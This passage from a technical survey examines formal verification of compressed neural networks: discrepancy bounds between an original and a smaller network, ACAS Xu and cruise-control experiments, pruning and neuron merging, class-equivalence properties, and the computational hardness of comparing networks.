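| Stay above −1.45 | −1.35 and below | Fails, since g reaches −1.5 | Yes, its minimum is −1.4 |
| Stay below 2.05 | 1.95 and above | Fails, since g reaches 2 | No, f(1) is 2.1 |

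The check fails for the last two requirements, but $f$ violates only one of them. A failed check therefore does not show whether $f$ violates a requirement. A loose epsilon causes further failures. With the merged zonotope's bound of 1.411, the check would fail even for the first requirement, because $g$ would have to stay below 0.789.

A failed check can still narrow the set of inputs left to verify, because the proof applies to each input separately. If $g(x)$ is outside the enlarged set $U_\epsilon$, then $f(x)$ is safe. In the second row, $g(x)$ is in $U_\epsilon$ only for $x$ up to −0.85, so $f$ needs verifying only on [−1, −0.85]. In the third row, the inputs left to verify are those in [0.975, 1], and evaluating $f$ once, at $x = 1$, reveals the violation.

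The bound also works in the other direction. If the original network $f$ stays more than epsilon away from every unsafe output, the compressed network $g$ is safe too. This helps an engineer who has already verified $f$ and wants to deploy $g$. But if $g$ is much smaller than $f$, verifying $g$ directly may be easier than computing epsilon.

### The ACAS Xu test

Xiang and Shao tried the transfer rule on 27 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They replaced each one with a network that has two hidden layers of 10 neurons, then checked property 3. This property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, because the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

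The rule settled 18 of the 27 networks, all of them safe. The other nine checks were inconclusive. Verifying the originals showed that six of those networks were safe and three were unsafe. Adding up the times and sorting the networks by outcome gives the following:

| Outcome | Networks | Range of epsilon | Time on originals | Time on compressed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7.2 s |
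| Uncertain, original safe | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4.2 s |
| Uncertain, original unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 1.7 s |
| All | 27 | 0.0013 to 0.1838 | 2,238 s | 13.1 s |

In the last row, verifying the compressed networks is about 170 times faster than verifying the originals, but the nine uncertain cases still require analyzing the original. That analysis takes 1,792 seconds. Adding the 13 seconds for the compressed networks brings the total to 1,805 seconds, about 19% less than verifying all the originals. Xiang and Shao describe the reduction in total time as significant.

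The saving is small because the rule failed on the five original networks that take longest to verify, which account for 77% of the total time. Among the 24 safe networks, the rule settled every one with an epsilon of up to 0.0254 and failed on the other six, which all had an epsilon of 0.0369 or more. Xiang and Shao also attribute the failures to the large errors. If smaller bounds had let the rule settle those six networks as well, the total time would have been about 22 seconds.

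The table doesn't show whether the six compressed networks really differed so much from their originals or whether the bounds were loose. The first problem would require a better compressed network, and the second a more precise analysis.

These totals also leave out the time needed to compute epsilon. Xiang and Shao don't report that time. The method saved 433 seconds over 27 networks, or 16 seconds per network. If computing epsilon took longer than that on average, the whole procedure was slower than verifying the originals directly, even without counting the time spent training the 27 compressed networks.

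### The circularity objection

Computing epsilon requires analyzing the merged network, which contains every neuron of $f$. Anyone who can do that could probably analyze $f$ alone, without $g$. This objection is hard to answer when there is only one property to verify and the method is exact, because the method must go through every on-off pattern of $f$ that occurs on $X$, as well as the patterns of $g$. An approximate analysis may be quick, but epsilon may then be too large to be useful.

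Differential verification avoids part of the problem, because it can bound $f - g$ tightly even when its bounds on $f$ are loose. But it works best on quantized copies, which take about as long to verify as $f$ does. A small student network is quick to verify, but finding its epsilon takes a full analysis of the merged network.

Proving a bound on the difference between two networks can take days. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a ReLU network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to predict the motion of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic behaviour, and a smaller network trained to imitate it. Proving that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes.

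Xiang and Shao's answer is that one has to compute epsilon only once. Suppose this takes time $T_\epsilon$, and each later check takes $T_f$ on the original and $T_g$ on the compressed network. The effort pays off after more than

$$\frac{T_\epsilon}{T_f - T_g}$$

checks. If every check on the smaller Lorenz network saved one second, it would take more than 320,000 checks to recover the 89 hours.

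All these checks must also use inputs from the region where epsilon holds. The ACAS Xu properties mostly concern different input boxes, so a single epsilon for all of them would have to cover a larger region. That would take more computation, and the maximum discrepancy would be the same or greater.

### One bound for many steps of a control loop

The answer is more convincing for a controller that runs hundreds of times in a row. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao analyze a car's adaptive cruise control. Every 0.01 seconds, a neural network reads the desired speed and time gap, the car's speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and outputs an acceleration command.

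In the test, the car ahead brakes. For three seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds times the following car's speed. Verifying this takes 300 steps, each with three parts:

1. Compute all the sensor values that the possible positions and speeds of the cars allow.
2. Pass this set through the network to get all possible acceleration commands.
3. Compute where the cars could be 0.01 seconds later.

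Xiang and Shao replaced the controller, which has five layers of 20 neurons, with a network that has two layers of five. The bound on the difference was 1.0234. At each step, they ran the set of sensor values through the small network and enlarged the resulting set of commands to account for the difference. This reduced the time for all 300 steps from 12.355 seconds to 1.099.

The result is not a valid proof, however, because the algorithm enlarges the commands by only half of epsilon, the mistake described earlier. The missing half is about 0.51 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation that ignores air resistance and the controller's reaction to the wider range of states, it adds 1.7 metres of uncertainty to the car's position after three seconds. It also makes the required distance less certain, because that distance depends on speed. Together, these effects reduce the guaranteed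 safety margin by about 3.5 metres. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, when the required distance is about 52 metres, so the conclusion probably still holds, but proving it would require repeating the computation with the full epsilon.

The algorithm also doesn't check that the sensor values stay within the region where epsilon holds. An extra test at each step would fix this.

Xiang and Shao describe finding epsilon as a "one-time offline computation" but don't say how long it took, so their cruise control timings don't establish a net saving. The method saves about 11 seconds on one run of the verification. If finding epsilon took longer than that, engineers would save time overall only by reusing it for other starting positions or requirements, which is a sound idea. *Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems Using Assured Compressed Models* (Shao, Wang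 and Xiang, 2023) applies the same approach to a network that models a magnetic levitation system and also reports a much shorter verification time.

### Removing stable neurons without changing the output

The discrepancy is exactly zero if an engineer removes only neurons that are linear on the whole input region. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so one can delete it. A neuron that is always on computes an affine function. If its weights are a linear combination of those of other always-on neurons in its layer, one can delete it and reconstruct its output from theirs in the next layer. If every neuron in a layer is either always on or always off, the whole layer is affine, so one can merge it into the next one.

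In the running example, both neurons of $f$ are unstable on [−1, 1]. On [0.6, 1], the first is always on and the second is always off, so $f(x) = 2.1x$ and the hidden layer is unnecessary. This formula does not hold on all of [−1, 1], since at $x = -1$ it gives −2.1 instead of −1.4.

Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, looked for neurons that are stable on every possible image, with each pixel free to take any value from 0 to 1. This region is much larger than the neighbourhood of a single image. Their algorithm has three steps:

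1. It runs the training images through the network. Any neuron that is on for some images and off for others is unstable.
2. For the remaining neurons, a mixed-integer program searches for an input that puts as many of them as possible into a state they haven't yet been in.
3. The algorithm crosses those neurons off the list and searches again. When the solver proves that no such input exists, all the neurons still on the list are stable.

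On classifiers of handwritten digits, the new algorithm was a median of 83 times faster than an earlier method that solved separate optimization problems for each neuron. It removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large classifiers without changing their output for any image.

The method could remove almost nothing unless the network was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to make more neurons stable. The penalty didn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The solver also limits network size. The largest networks had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, and many runs on the digit classifiers reached the three-hour limit at about that size.

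Serra and colleagues also measured how well the training images alone, without a proof, identify stable neurons. About 1% of the neurons that appeared stable on those images changed state on the test images. This shortcut would be almost right, but deleting the neurons that changed state could change the output.

Bounds that take less computation can also prove that neurons are stable. If a box or linear bound shows that a neuron's input stays above zero, the neuron is always on. A loose bound may leave some stable neurons undetected, but it never classifies an unstable neuron as stable. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses such bounds to shrink a network before passing it to a verifier such as $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. The reduced network has exactly the same outputs as the original on the region being verified, so there is no epsilon to compute, and a failed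 proof is as informative as it would be for the original network.

### Merging similar neurons

Some neurons aren't stable but vary so little that a constant can replace them. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, group neurons whose outputs on $X$ all stay within a small tolerance of the same value. They delete these neurons and turn the next layer's biases into intervals by adding the range of contributions the neurons could have made.

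For the example network $f$ on the region [0.5, 0.6], the second neuron's input lies between −0.04 and 0.05, so its output lies in [0, 0.05]. Deleting the neuron and keeping its possible contribution gives

$$f(x) \in 2.1x + [-0.05,\, 0].$$

This is sound because the interval contains every value that the deleted neuron could have added. The construction provides the error bound, so a merged network need not be analyzed afterwards. This largely avoids the circularity objection.

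The method still needs bounds on the neurons to determine which to delete. Computing them with zonotopes would take most of the computation that the reduction is supposed to save. Ladner and Althoff instead use boxes to bound the next layer's neurons, delete the similar ones and pass the zonotope only through those that remain. They start with very few neurons and keep more if the proof fails. In the worst case, they verify the original network.

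Ladner and Althoff tested the method on three networks that classify digits, with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, allowing every pixel to change by 0.01. The reduced networks kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, and the method still verified all the images. In an earlier version of the work, *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, they found that verification time depended mainly on the number of neurons left.

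The savings vary with the network and shrink as the input region grows. For a ReLU classifier with six layers of 200 neurons and a tolerance of 0.005, the results were:

| Largest change to each pixel | Neurons remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29% |
| 0.002 | 35% |
| 0.005 | 56% |

Raising the tolerance didn't help much. At the largest pixel change, a tolerance of 0.1 still left 55% of the neurons, and the method could no longer verify 24% of the images.

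These reduced networks help with verification but cannot be deployed in place of the original, since each is valid only near one image and has intervals for biases. A verifier can reuse a reduced network on any smaller region inside $X$, for example after splitting $X$. Ladner and Althoff also suggest reusing one in a control loop. In their example, a hovering drone's state hardly changes, so a single reduced controller can serve many steps as long as the state stays within the region it was built for.

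Pavithra Prabhakar's method in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* groups neurons that have the same bias, the same activation function and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Neurons in a group produce the same output for every input, so the method doesn't require an input region. One neuron can replace the group if its outgoing weights are the sums of the group's outgoing weights. In Prabhakar's small example, two neurons each connect to the same neuron in the next layer with a weight of 2. If the two form a group, the neuron that replaces them connects to it with a weight of 4.

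Prabhakar's approximate version allows biases and weight sums to differ slightly and bounds the resulting change in the output. For example, if a network computes ReLU(2.1x) + ReLU(2x) on [−1, 1], replacing both neurons with a single ReLU(2x), counted twice, changes the output by at most 0.1. In deeper networks, later layers can amplify such errors, so merging more neurons generally gives a larger bound.

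### Repairing a network whose bound is too large

If the discrepancy bound exceeds the tolerance, an engineer can retrain the compressed network and compute the bound again. Mo and colleagues automated this process. Their method analyzes the merged network to find the largest difference for each output and compares the result with a target. If the compressed network misses the target, the method retrains it for a few passes over a new dataset and repeats the analysis.

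Mo and colleagues move the training targets gradually because, they say, training $g$ directly on the outputs of $f$ tends to cause overfitting and reduce accuracy. Each new target is the current output of $g$ plus a fraction of the largest difference. For the example pair and a fraction of one tenth, the first round would raise the target by 0.01 at every input, including those from 0 to 0.5, where the two networks already agree. The correction is crude, so the loop must repeat the analysis to check whether it helped.

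They tested the repair on the quantized digit classifier described earlier, aiming to cut the discrepancy by a third in at most ten rounds of retraining. For an image of the digit 9, the largest difference, averaged over the ten scores, fell from 0.8283 to 0.1053. Across all ten chosen images, this average ranged from 0.42 to 0.83 before the repair and from 0.06 to 0.15 afterward. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 91% to 98%, the same as the original network's.

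The discrepancy bounds cover only inputs near ten images, while the accuracy figure covers the whole test set. The retraining data included those ten images and ten others that the original network had misclassified, so the bounds may have improved less around other images. A guarantee for another image would need its own analysis. Chen and colleagues pursue the same goal with student-teacher training (also called knowledge distillation) and relate the training loss directly to the discrepancy. Both approaches need a new bound after retraining, because the old one applies to the network before retraining.

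### Reusing the original network's proof

Engineers who have already verified $f$ can reuse parts of its proof for $g$ without computing epsilon. *MUC-G4* starts with a proof that splits on the signs of unstable neurons. Each branch ends in a contradiction, meaning that no input both matches the branch's signs and violates the property. Often only a few of the signs cause the contradiction, so the method removes the others until it has a minimal set that is still contradictory.

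In the running example, the two neurons of $f$ can't both be off. They can't both be off in $g$ either, because that would require $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0.5$. A linear program can confirm this without repeating the search, and the verifier can then skip every branch that contains this combination. If a combination that was impossible in $f$ is possible in $g$, the verifier has to search those branches again.

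Reusing the proofs made verification 14.1 times faster on average for two properties on quantized versions of the ACAS Xu networks. It also settled about a third of the problems the solver couldn't decide by itself. In 94% of cases, at least 95% of the old contradictions still held. On digit classifiers with 20% of their connections removed, reusing the proofs made verification 9.2 times faster on average, but much slower in three cases.

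The developers compared the method with a simple solver they had written themselves, so that other verifiers' search strategies wouldn't affect the results. They acknowledge that the solver's overall speed may be unsatisfactory. The speedups show that old contradictions are worth keeping, but they don't show that the method is faster than running a leading verifier on $g$ from scratch.

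## When a small output difference changes the predicted class

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. (The ACAS Xu networks choose the lowest, which only reverses the signs.) Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent on $X$ if they return the same class for every input in $X$:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i g_i(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X.$$

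*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends epsilon-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and Top-1 equivalence for classifiers. *CEG4N* (2022) uses Top-1 equivalence to check networks while quantizing them.

A small difference between two networks' outputs doesn't guarantee that they predict the same class, nor does a large difference mean that they predict different classes. Suppose the original network $f$ gives two classes the scores 0.51 and 0.50, and the compressed network $g$ gives them 0.49 and 0.50. The scores differ by at most 0.02, but $f$ predicts the first class and $g$ predicts the second. If $f$ instead gives 3 and 1, and $g$ gives 8 and 6, both scores differ by 5, but both networks predict the first class.

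Each network in the example pair becomes a classifier if we treat its output as the score of class A and add a class B that always scores 1.5. Then $f$ predicts A when $x$ is above 5/7, or about 0.714, and $g$ predicts A when $x$ is above 0.75. The networks predict different classes between these two thresholds, although their discrepancy is only 0.1.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls agreement on every possible input a very strong requirement that is highly unlikely to hold in practice. It suggests requiring agreement only on a chosen set of images and slightly brighter or darker versions of them.

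### The margin rule

A bound on the discrepancy does prove agreement wherever $f$'s leading class is far enough ahead. Suppose every score differs by at most $\epsilon$, and class $k$ leads every other class in $f$ by more than $2\epsilon$. For any other class $j$,

$$g_k(x) - g_j(x) \;\ge\; (f_k(x) - \epsilon) - (f_j(x) + \epsilon) \;=\; f_k(x) - f_j(x) - 2\epsilon \;>\; 0.$$

Suppose each output of the compressed network $g$ is within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding output of the original network $f$. If $f$ scores class $k$ more than $2\epsilon$ above every other class, then $g$ also scores $k$ highest. The factor of 2 is necessary because one score can fall by $\epsilon$ while the other rises by $\epsilon$. For example, if $f$ gives two classes scores of 1 and 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $g$ may give both 0.9.

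In the example, the rule proves agreement when class A's score in $f$ differs from 1.5 by more than 0.2, which is true for every $x$ below 0.619 or above 0.810.

The rule also works with $f$ and $g$ swapped, which is useful because a deployed device runs only $g$. If $g$'s leading class is more than $2\epsilon$ ahead, the original network would have chosen the same class. The device can check this for each input and pass any that fail to a person or a larger computer.

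The rule can cover more inputs if the network has larger leads or if $\epsilon$ is computed on a smaller region. *MCEL* (2026) trains quantized networks to have larger leads, so that errors in their parameters are less likely to change the label. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) uses a smaller region for recourse, a change to the input that would lead to a different decision. It takes the largest score difference in a small ball around the changed input.

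The rule can be hard to satisfy, as some recent error bounds show. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) extends VeryDiff to networks that run on encrypted data. These networks can only add and multiply, so polynomials replace their activation functions. The table compares the proven error bound with the range of scores on sample data for a credit-risk classifier and two digit classifiers. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

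| Network | Range of scores | Proven error | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, ReLU | −5.3 to 3.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Digits, 4 layers, ReLU | −32.0 to 19.7 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| Digits, 6 layers, ReLU | −39.4 to 25.2 | 9.34 | 18.68 |
| Digits, 4 layers, GELU | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Digits, 6 layers, GELU | −40.3 to 16.7 | 0.046 | 0.092 |

For the GELU networks, the rule covers almost any input that isn't a near tie, but for the six-layer ReLU network, the leading digit must be ahead by more than a quarter of the whole range. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.07 percentage points in any of the five cases, so the large leads required for the ReLU networks may be mostly due to loose bounds.

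### Bounding the gap between two scores

The factor of 2 assumes that the errors in the two scores push in opposite directions. We can avoid this assumption by directly bounding the change in the gap between them,

$$D_{kj}(x) = \big(f_k(x) - f_j(x)\big) - \big(g_k(x) - g_j(x)\big).$$

If $D_{kj}$ never exceeds $\beta$, then $k$ outscores $j$ in $g$ wherever it outscores $j$ by more than $\beta$ in $f$. The smallest such $\beta$ is at most $2\epsilon$, and it can be much smaller because errors common to both scores cancel. For example, if the scores change from 3 and 1 to 8 and 6, $D_{kj}$ is zero, while $2\epsilon$ is 10. *Lock-in EP* (2026), which concerns networks on oscillator hardware, uses the same cancellation to ignore error terms that don't depend on the class.

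To compute $\beta$, one can add a layer to the merged network that subtracts one score from another. With a difference zonotope, one subtracts one class's entries from the other's before summing the absolute values.

In the example, class B has the same score in both networks, so the gap between A and B changes only by $f - g$, which lies between 0 and 0.1. If A leads by more than 0.1 in $f$, it must also lead in $g$, so the networks agree for every $x$ above 0.762. They also agree wherever B leads in $f$, because A's score is never higher in $g$ than in $f$. Only the inputs from 0.714 to 0.762 remain unsettled, and the networks do disagree on most of them.

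### Why difference bounds rarely help to prove Top-1 equivalence

VeryDiff checks Top-1 equivalence by solving a linear program for each ordered pair of classes $k$ and $j$. The program maximizes $g_j - g_k$ over the zonotopes, subject to $k$ being the top class in $f$ and $f - g$ staying within the difference zonotope. If no maximum is positive, the networks are Top-1 equivalent on the region. Otherwise, VeryDiff tests whether it has found a real counterexample and, if not, splits the region.

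Teuber and colleagues expected the tight difference bounds to help here, as they had for epsilon-equivalence. But on two sets of pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved slightly less with them than without:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs with difference bounds | Proofs without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned and retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Pruned only | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |

It also found fewer counterexamples and was slower in the median case, because computing the extra zonotope takes time that could go into splitting.

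They explain this geometrically. We can plot $k$'s lead over $j$ on a line, with $k$ winning to the right of zero. Top-1 equivalence has to hold for all outputs of $f$ at or above zero. To find where $g$'s outputs could lie, we shift each of these points by every amount that the difference bound allows. If the bound allows any shift to the left, however small, a point at zero crosses into the region where $j$ wins. But if we only had to consider outputs of $f$ at 0.6 or more, and the largest shift to the left were 0.5, $g$'s outputs would all be at 0.1 or more.

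Teuber and colleagues conclude too broadly that differential verification can't help with Top-1 equivalence, whichever kind of set is used, whenever the difference bound allows a shift that changes the predicted class. Their argument treats the shift as independent of the output's position, but zonotopes can link the two through shared noise symbols.

For example, let $f$ have the scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in [−1, 1], and let $g$ multiply both by 1.1. The labels agree. The difference zonotope allows the gap between the scores to shift by up to 0.15 in either direction, but it also records that the shift is proportional to the gap, so the linear program proves equivalence without a split. Without the difference zonotope, the program can't rule out that $g$ scores the second class 1.1 higher than the first while $f$ scores the first class higher.

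Difference bounds can also help on a part of the region where $k$ leads by a clear margin in $f$ but the bounds on $g$ are too loose to show the same. This should be uncommon for similar networks, because the bounds on $f$ and $g$ are usually about equally loose. In the experiments, difference bounds sped up one proof by a factor of 17.4, though they didn't help overall. The argument offers an explanation of the usual result for pruned networks, but it doesn't prove that difference bounds can never help.

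### Requiring agreement only where f is confident

Because compression nearly always moves the boundary between classes a little, Teuber and colleagues drop the requirement near that boundary. They use the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

People commonly read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence in its answer. The new property, delta-Top-1 equivalence, requires $g$ to choose the same class as $f$ on every input where $f$'s confidence is at least $\delta$, with $0.5 \le \delta < 1$. Unlike the share-based guarantee of Li and colleagues, this property specifies which inputs it covers, and running $f$ on an input shows whether it is covered.

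Softmax isn't piecewise linear, so a linear program can't include it directly. But a confidence of at least $\delta$ in class $i$ implies a minimum lead. Multiplying by the denominator and moving the terms with $e^{z_i}$ to one side gives

$$(1 - \delta)\, e^{z_i} \;\ge\; \delta \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_j} .$$

Every term of the sum is positive, so the left side is also at least $\delta e^{z_j}$ for each single $j$. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

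$$z_i - z_j \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\delta}{1 - \delta} .$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, the minimum lead is $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. VeryDiff requires $k$ to lead by at least this much in $f$, while $g$ only has to rank $k$ first. This provides the margin that the geometric argument requires.

With two classes, the lead condition is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more classes, it also admits some inputs that the network classifies with less confidence. If four other classes all trail by 2.20, the confidence is only 69%. The proof is still sound because it covers every input the property concerns, but it may fail on one of the extra inputs.

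| δ | Minimum lead | Margin rule is enough if epsilon is below | Lowest confidence admitted, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | never | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 96% |
| 0.9999999 | 16.12 | 8.06 | nearly 100% |

A proof of epsilon-equivalence can therefore imply delta-Top-1 equivalence. The digit-classifier proofs with an epsilon of 1 also show that the networks predict the same class wherever $f$ is at least 90% confident.

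### The particle-jet experiment

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Hardware there must decide in real time which collisions to record, so small networks are valuable. The researchers trained four networks to sort jets into five classes from 16 measurements, then removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and briefly retrained the networks, which gave 40 compressed versions. They tested each version with every combination of five input boxes and eight values of $\delta$, for a total of 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

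VeryDiff certified 77 queries and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN certified 18. On the queries both solved, VeryDiff was about 324 times faster in the median case. As in the other comparisons, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN ran on a single CPU thread.

The difference zonotope accounts for little of the lead in the number of proofs, since VeryDiff certified 73 queries without it. It mainly increased speed, by up to 677-fold at a $\delta$ of 0.99. For one network at a $\delta$ of 0.9, VeryDiff finished the proof in 300 seconds with the difference zonotope but had covered only 19% of the input box after ten minutes without it. On the rice classifiers that the researchers pruned without retraining, difference bounds raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236.

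Of the 1,600 particle-jet queries, 1,427 had real counterexamples, so no proof was possible for them. Some of these are unsurprising, because pruning had cut the accuracy of 17 networks from about 75% to between 33% and 56%. The other 23 networks stayed within 1.1 percentage points of their originals. Even if all 680 queries on the 17 damaged networks had counterexamples, at least 747 of the 920 queries on these 23 did too. A compressed network with nearly the same accuracy as its original could therefore still disagree with it, even on inputs where the original was confident.

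### Relying on the original's confidence

One objection is that the guarantee depends on a number that may mean little. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten raises its confidence without changing its labels, so a $\delta$ of 0.9 can cover most of the region for one network and almost none for another.

In the two-class example, $f$ reaches a confidence of 0.9 only for $x$ below −0.22, where it always predicts B. Its confidence never reaches 0.95, so the property holds for any $g$ at that threshold. A certificate is hard to interpret unless we know how many realistic inputs reach the threshold.

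Teuber and colleagues reply that $f$ is the trusted reference, including its confidence. They also point to work on calibration, which trains networks so that their confidence matches how often they are right. The reply is reasonable if engineers have validated $f$ and only want to know whether compression preserved its behaviour, but weaker if they have validated only the labels $f$ predicts, because its confidence also determines which inputs the certificate covers.

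If $f$ confidently misclassifies an input, the guarantee requires $g$ to make the same mistake. If retraining corrected the error in $g$, the verifier would report the correction as a counterexample. This problem remains even if $f$ is calibrated, because a calibrated network is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Engineers who want $g$ to be correct have to verify that separately, against a requirement independent of $f$.

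The property also does not depend on $g$'s confidence. It is violated if $f$ is 95% confident in one class and $g$ narrowly prefers another, even if the system would refer that uncertain answer to a person. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* relaxes the similar requirement that one network give two nearby inputs the same label, so that the labels must match only if both answers are confident. On an ACAS Xu network with a confidence threshold of 0.6, its tool proved this version in just under two hours but timed out on the version with a one-sided threshold. The same change would suit a compressed classifier whose uncertain answers go to a human reviewer.

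## How cost and looseness grow

An exact comparison of two networks may take too long to finish, and an approximate one may return a bound too loose to use. Complexity theory explains why no known method avoids both problems on every pair of networks. Trained networks are usually far easier to compare than the worst case, but extra layers, unstable neurons and wider input regions still make the comparison harder.

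### Finding a bad input is NP-complete

The basic question for a single ReLU network is whether any input in a given set produces an output in a second given set. Both sets are described by linear inequalities. If the second set contains the unsafe outputs, a "yes" means that the network violates its safety requirement.

This question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

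Katz and colleagues published a proof with their verifier Reluplex, but it had a gap. They used the bad input as the short certificate without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed the gap by using a list of which neurons are on and off. Fixing these states leaves only linear constraints, which a linear program can check in polynomial time.

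By the same argument, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is at most some constant. Stable neurons are linear on the input region, so only unstable neurons add on-off patterns to check. With 20 unstable neurons, there are at most about a million patterns, each requiring one linear program.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, or for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Even very coarse quantization therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to verify.

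### From one network to two

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* shows that comparing two networks is just as hard as verifying one. The proof turns any question about one network into a question about a pair, where the second network is a copy of the first with a bump added to every output. The bump reaches epsilon exactly at the inputs where the answer to the original question is "yes".

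Suppose we want to know whether the example network $f$ ever outputs 2.05 or more on [−1, 1]. With an epsilon of 0.1, the second network is

$$f(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.2 - v(x)\big), \qquad v(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2.15 - f(x)\big).$$

The bump is at least 0.1 exactly when $v(x)$ is at most 0.1, which happens exactly when $f(x)$ is at least 2.05. At $x = 1$, $f$ outputs 2.1, so $v$ is 0.05 and the bump is 0.15. The two networks therefore aren't 0.1-equivalent, which confirms that $f$ reaches 2.05. With several constraints, a few more ReLUs compute the largest of their $v$ values.

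The extra neurons increase the network's size only polynomially, so a fast equivalence checker could also solve every problem in NP quickly. Deciding whether two networks violate epsilon-equivalence is NP-complete, and deciding whether they satisfy it is coNP-complete. A violation therefore has a short proof, but equivalence may not.

Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. A violation requires $g$ to score another class strictly higher, but the original single-network problem allows equality, so they first showed that this problem remains NP-complete with strict inequalities. Delta-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard, but they didn't prove that its violations always have short proofs, because their argument doesn't cover softmax.

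### Hardness with only a few inputs

One can enumerate all the regions on which a network is affine and solve a linear program on each. For a network with $m$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, this takes time roughly proportional to $n^{hm}$, which is polynomial in the width $n$ if $h$ and $m$ are fixed. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but with six hidden layers its exponent is still 30.

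Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, at a fixed depth, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Their proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, enumerating the regions is essentially optimal at a fixed depth.

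Froese and colleagues' proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph in which each node has one of $k$ colours. The problem is to find one node of each colour such that every two are connected. They build a network with one input per colour, whose value selects a node. The network adds 1 for every input that selects a node exactly, and 1 for every connected pair of selected nodes. With five colours, its maximum is 15 if a solution exists and at most 14 otherwise. Finding the network's maximum therefore solves the graph problem.

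The problem is hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. The example pair is easy because it has one input and one hidden layer.

Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. For networks with two hidden layers, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output is zero for every input. Merging two networks turns the question of whether they are identical into this one. Suppose a method always returned a bound at most 1,000 times the true discrepancy. It would have to return zero for identical networks and a positive number for all others, so it would decide whether they are identical. Unless P equals NP, every sound polynomial-time method must therefore exceed the true discrepancy by more than a factor of 1,000, or any other factor, on some pairs. (With one hidden layer, one can check in polynomial time whether two networks agree on all possible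 inputs.)

These theorems concern networks built to encode graphs and logical formulas. The time needed to analyze a network trained to avoid collisions depends on how many linear pieces that network actually has, so the theorems don't determine that time.

### Counting the exact pieces

Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a plane where its ReLU input is zero. Let $R(n, m)$ be the largest number of regions that $n$ planes can create in a space with $m$ dimensions. The existing planes cut a new plane into at most $R(n, m-1)$ parts, because the new plane has one dimension fewer than the space. Each part splits one region in two, so

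$$R(n+1, m) = R(n, m) + R(n, m-1).$$

With no planes there is one region. The binomial coefficients follow the same rule, which gives

$$R(n, m) = \binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{m}.$$

For one input, this is $n + 1$. The four hidden neurons of the example pair could create five pieces, but they create only four because two of them switch at $x = 0$. For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives

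$$1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 + 230{,}300 + 2{,}118{,}760 = 2{,}369{,}936 .$$

The theorem of Xiang and colleagues allows for $2^{50}$ patterns, about a quadrillion, but nearly all of them are impossible because five inputs can't control 50 neurons independently.

Merging the network with an equally wide one gives 100 planes and at most 79,375,496 regions, over 33 times the limit for one network. Each later layer can multiply the number of regions by up to as much as the first layer did. After six layers, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{38}$ regions for one network and $3 \times 10^{47}$ for the pair.

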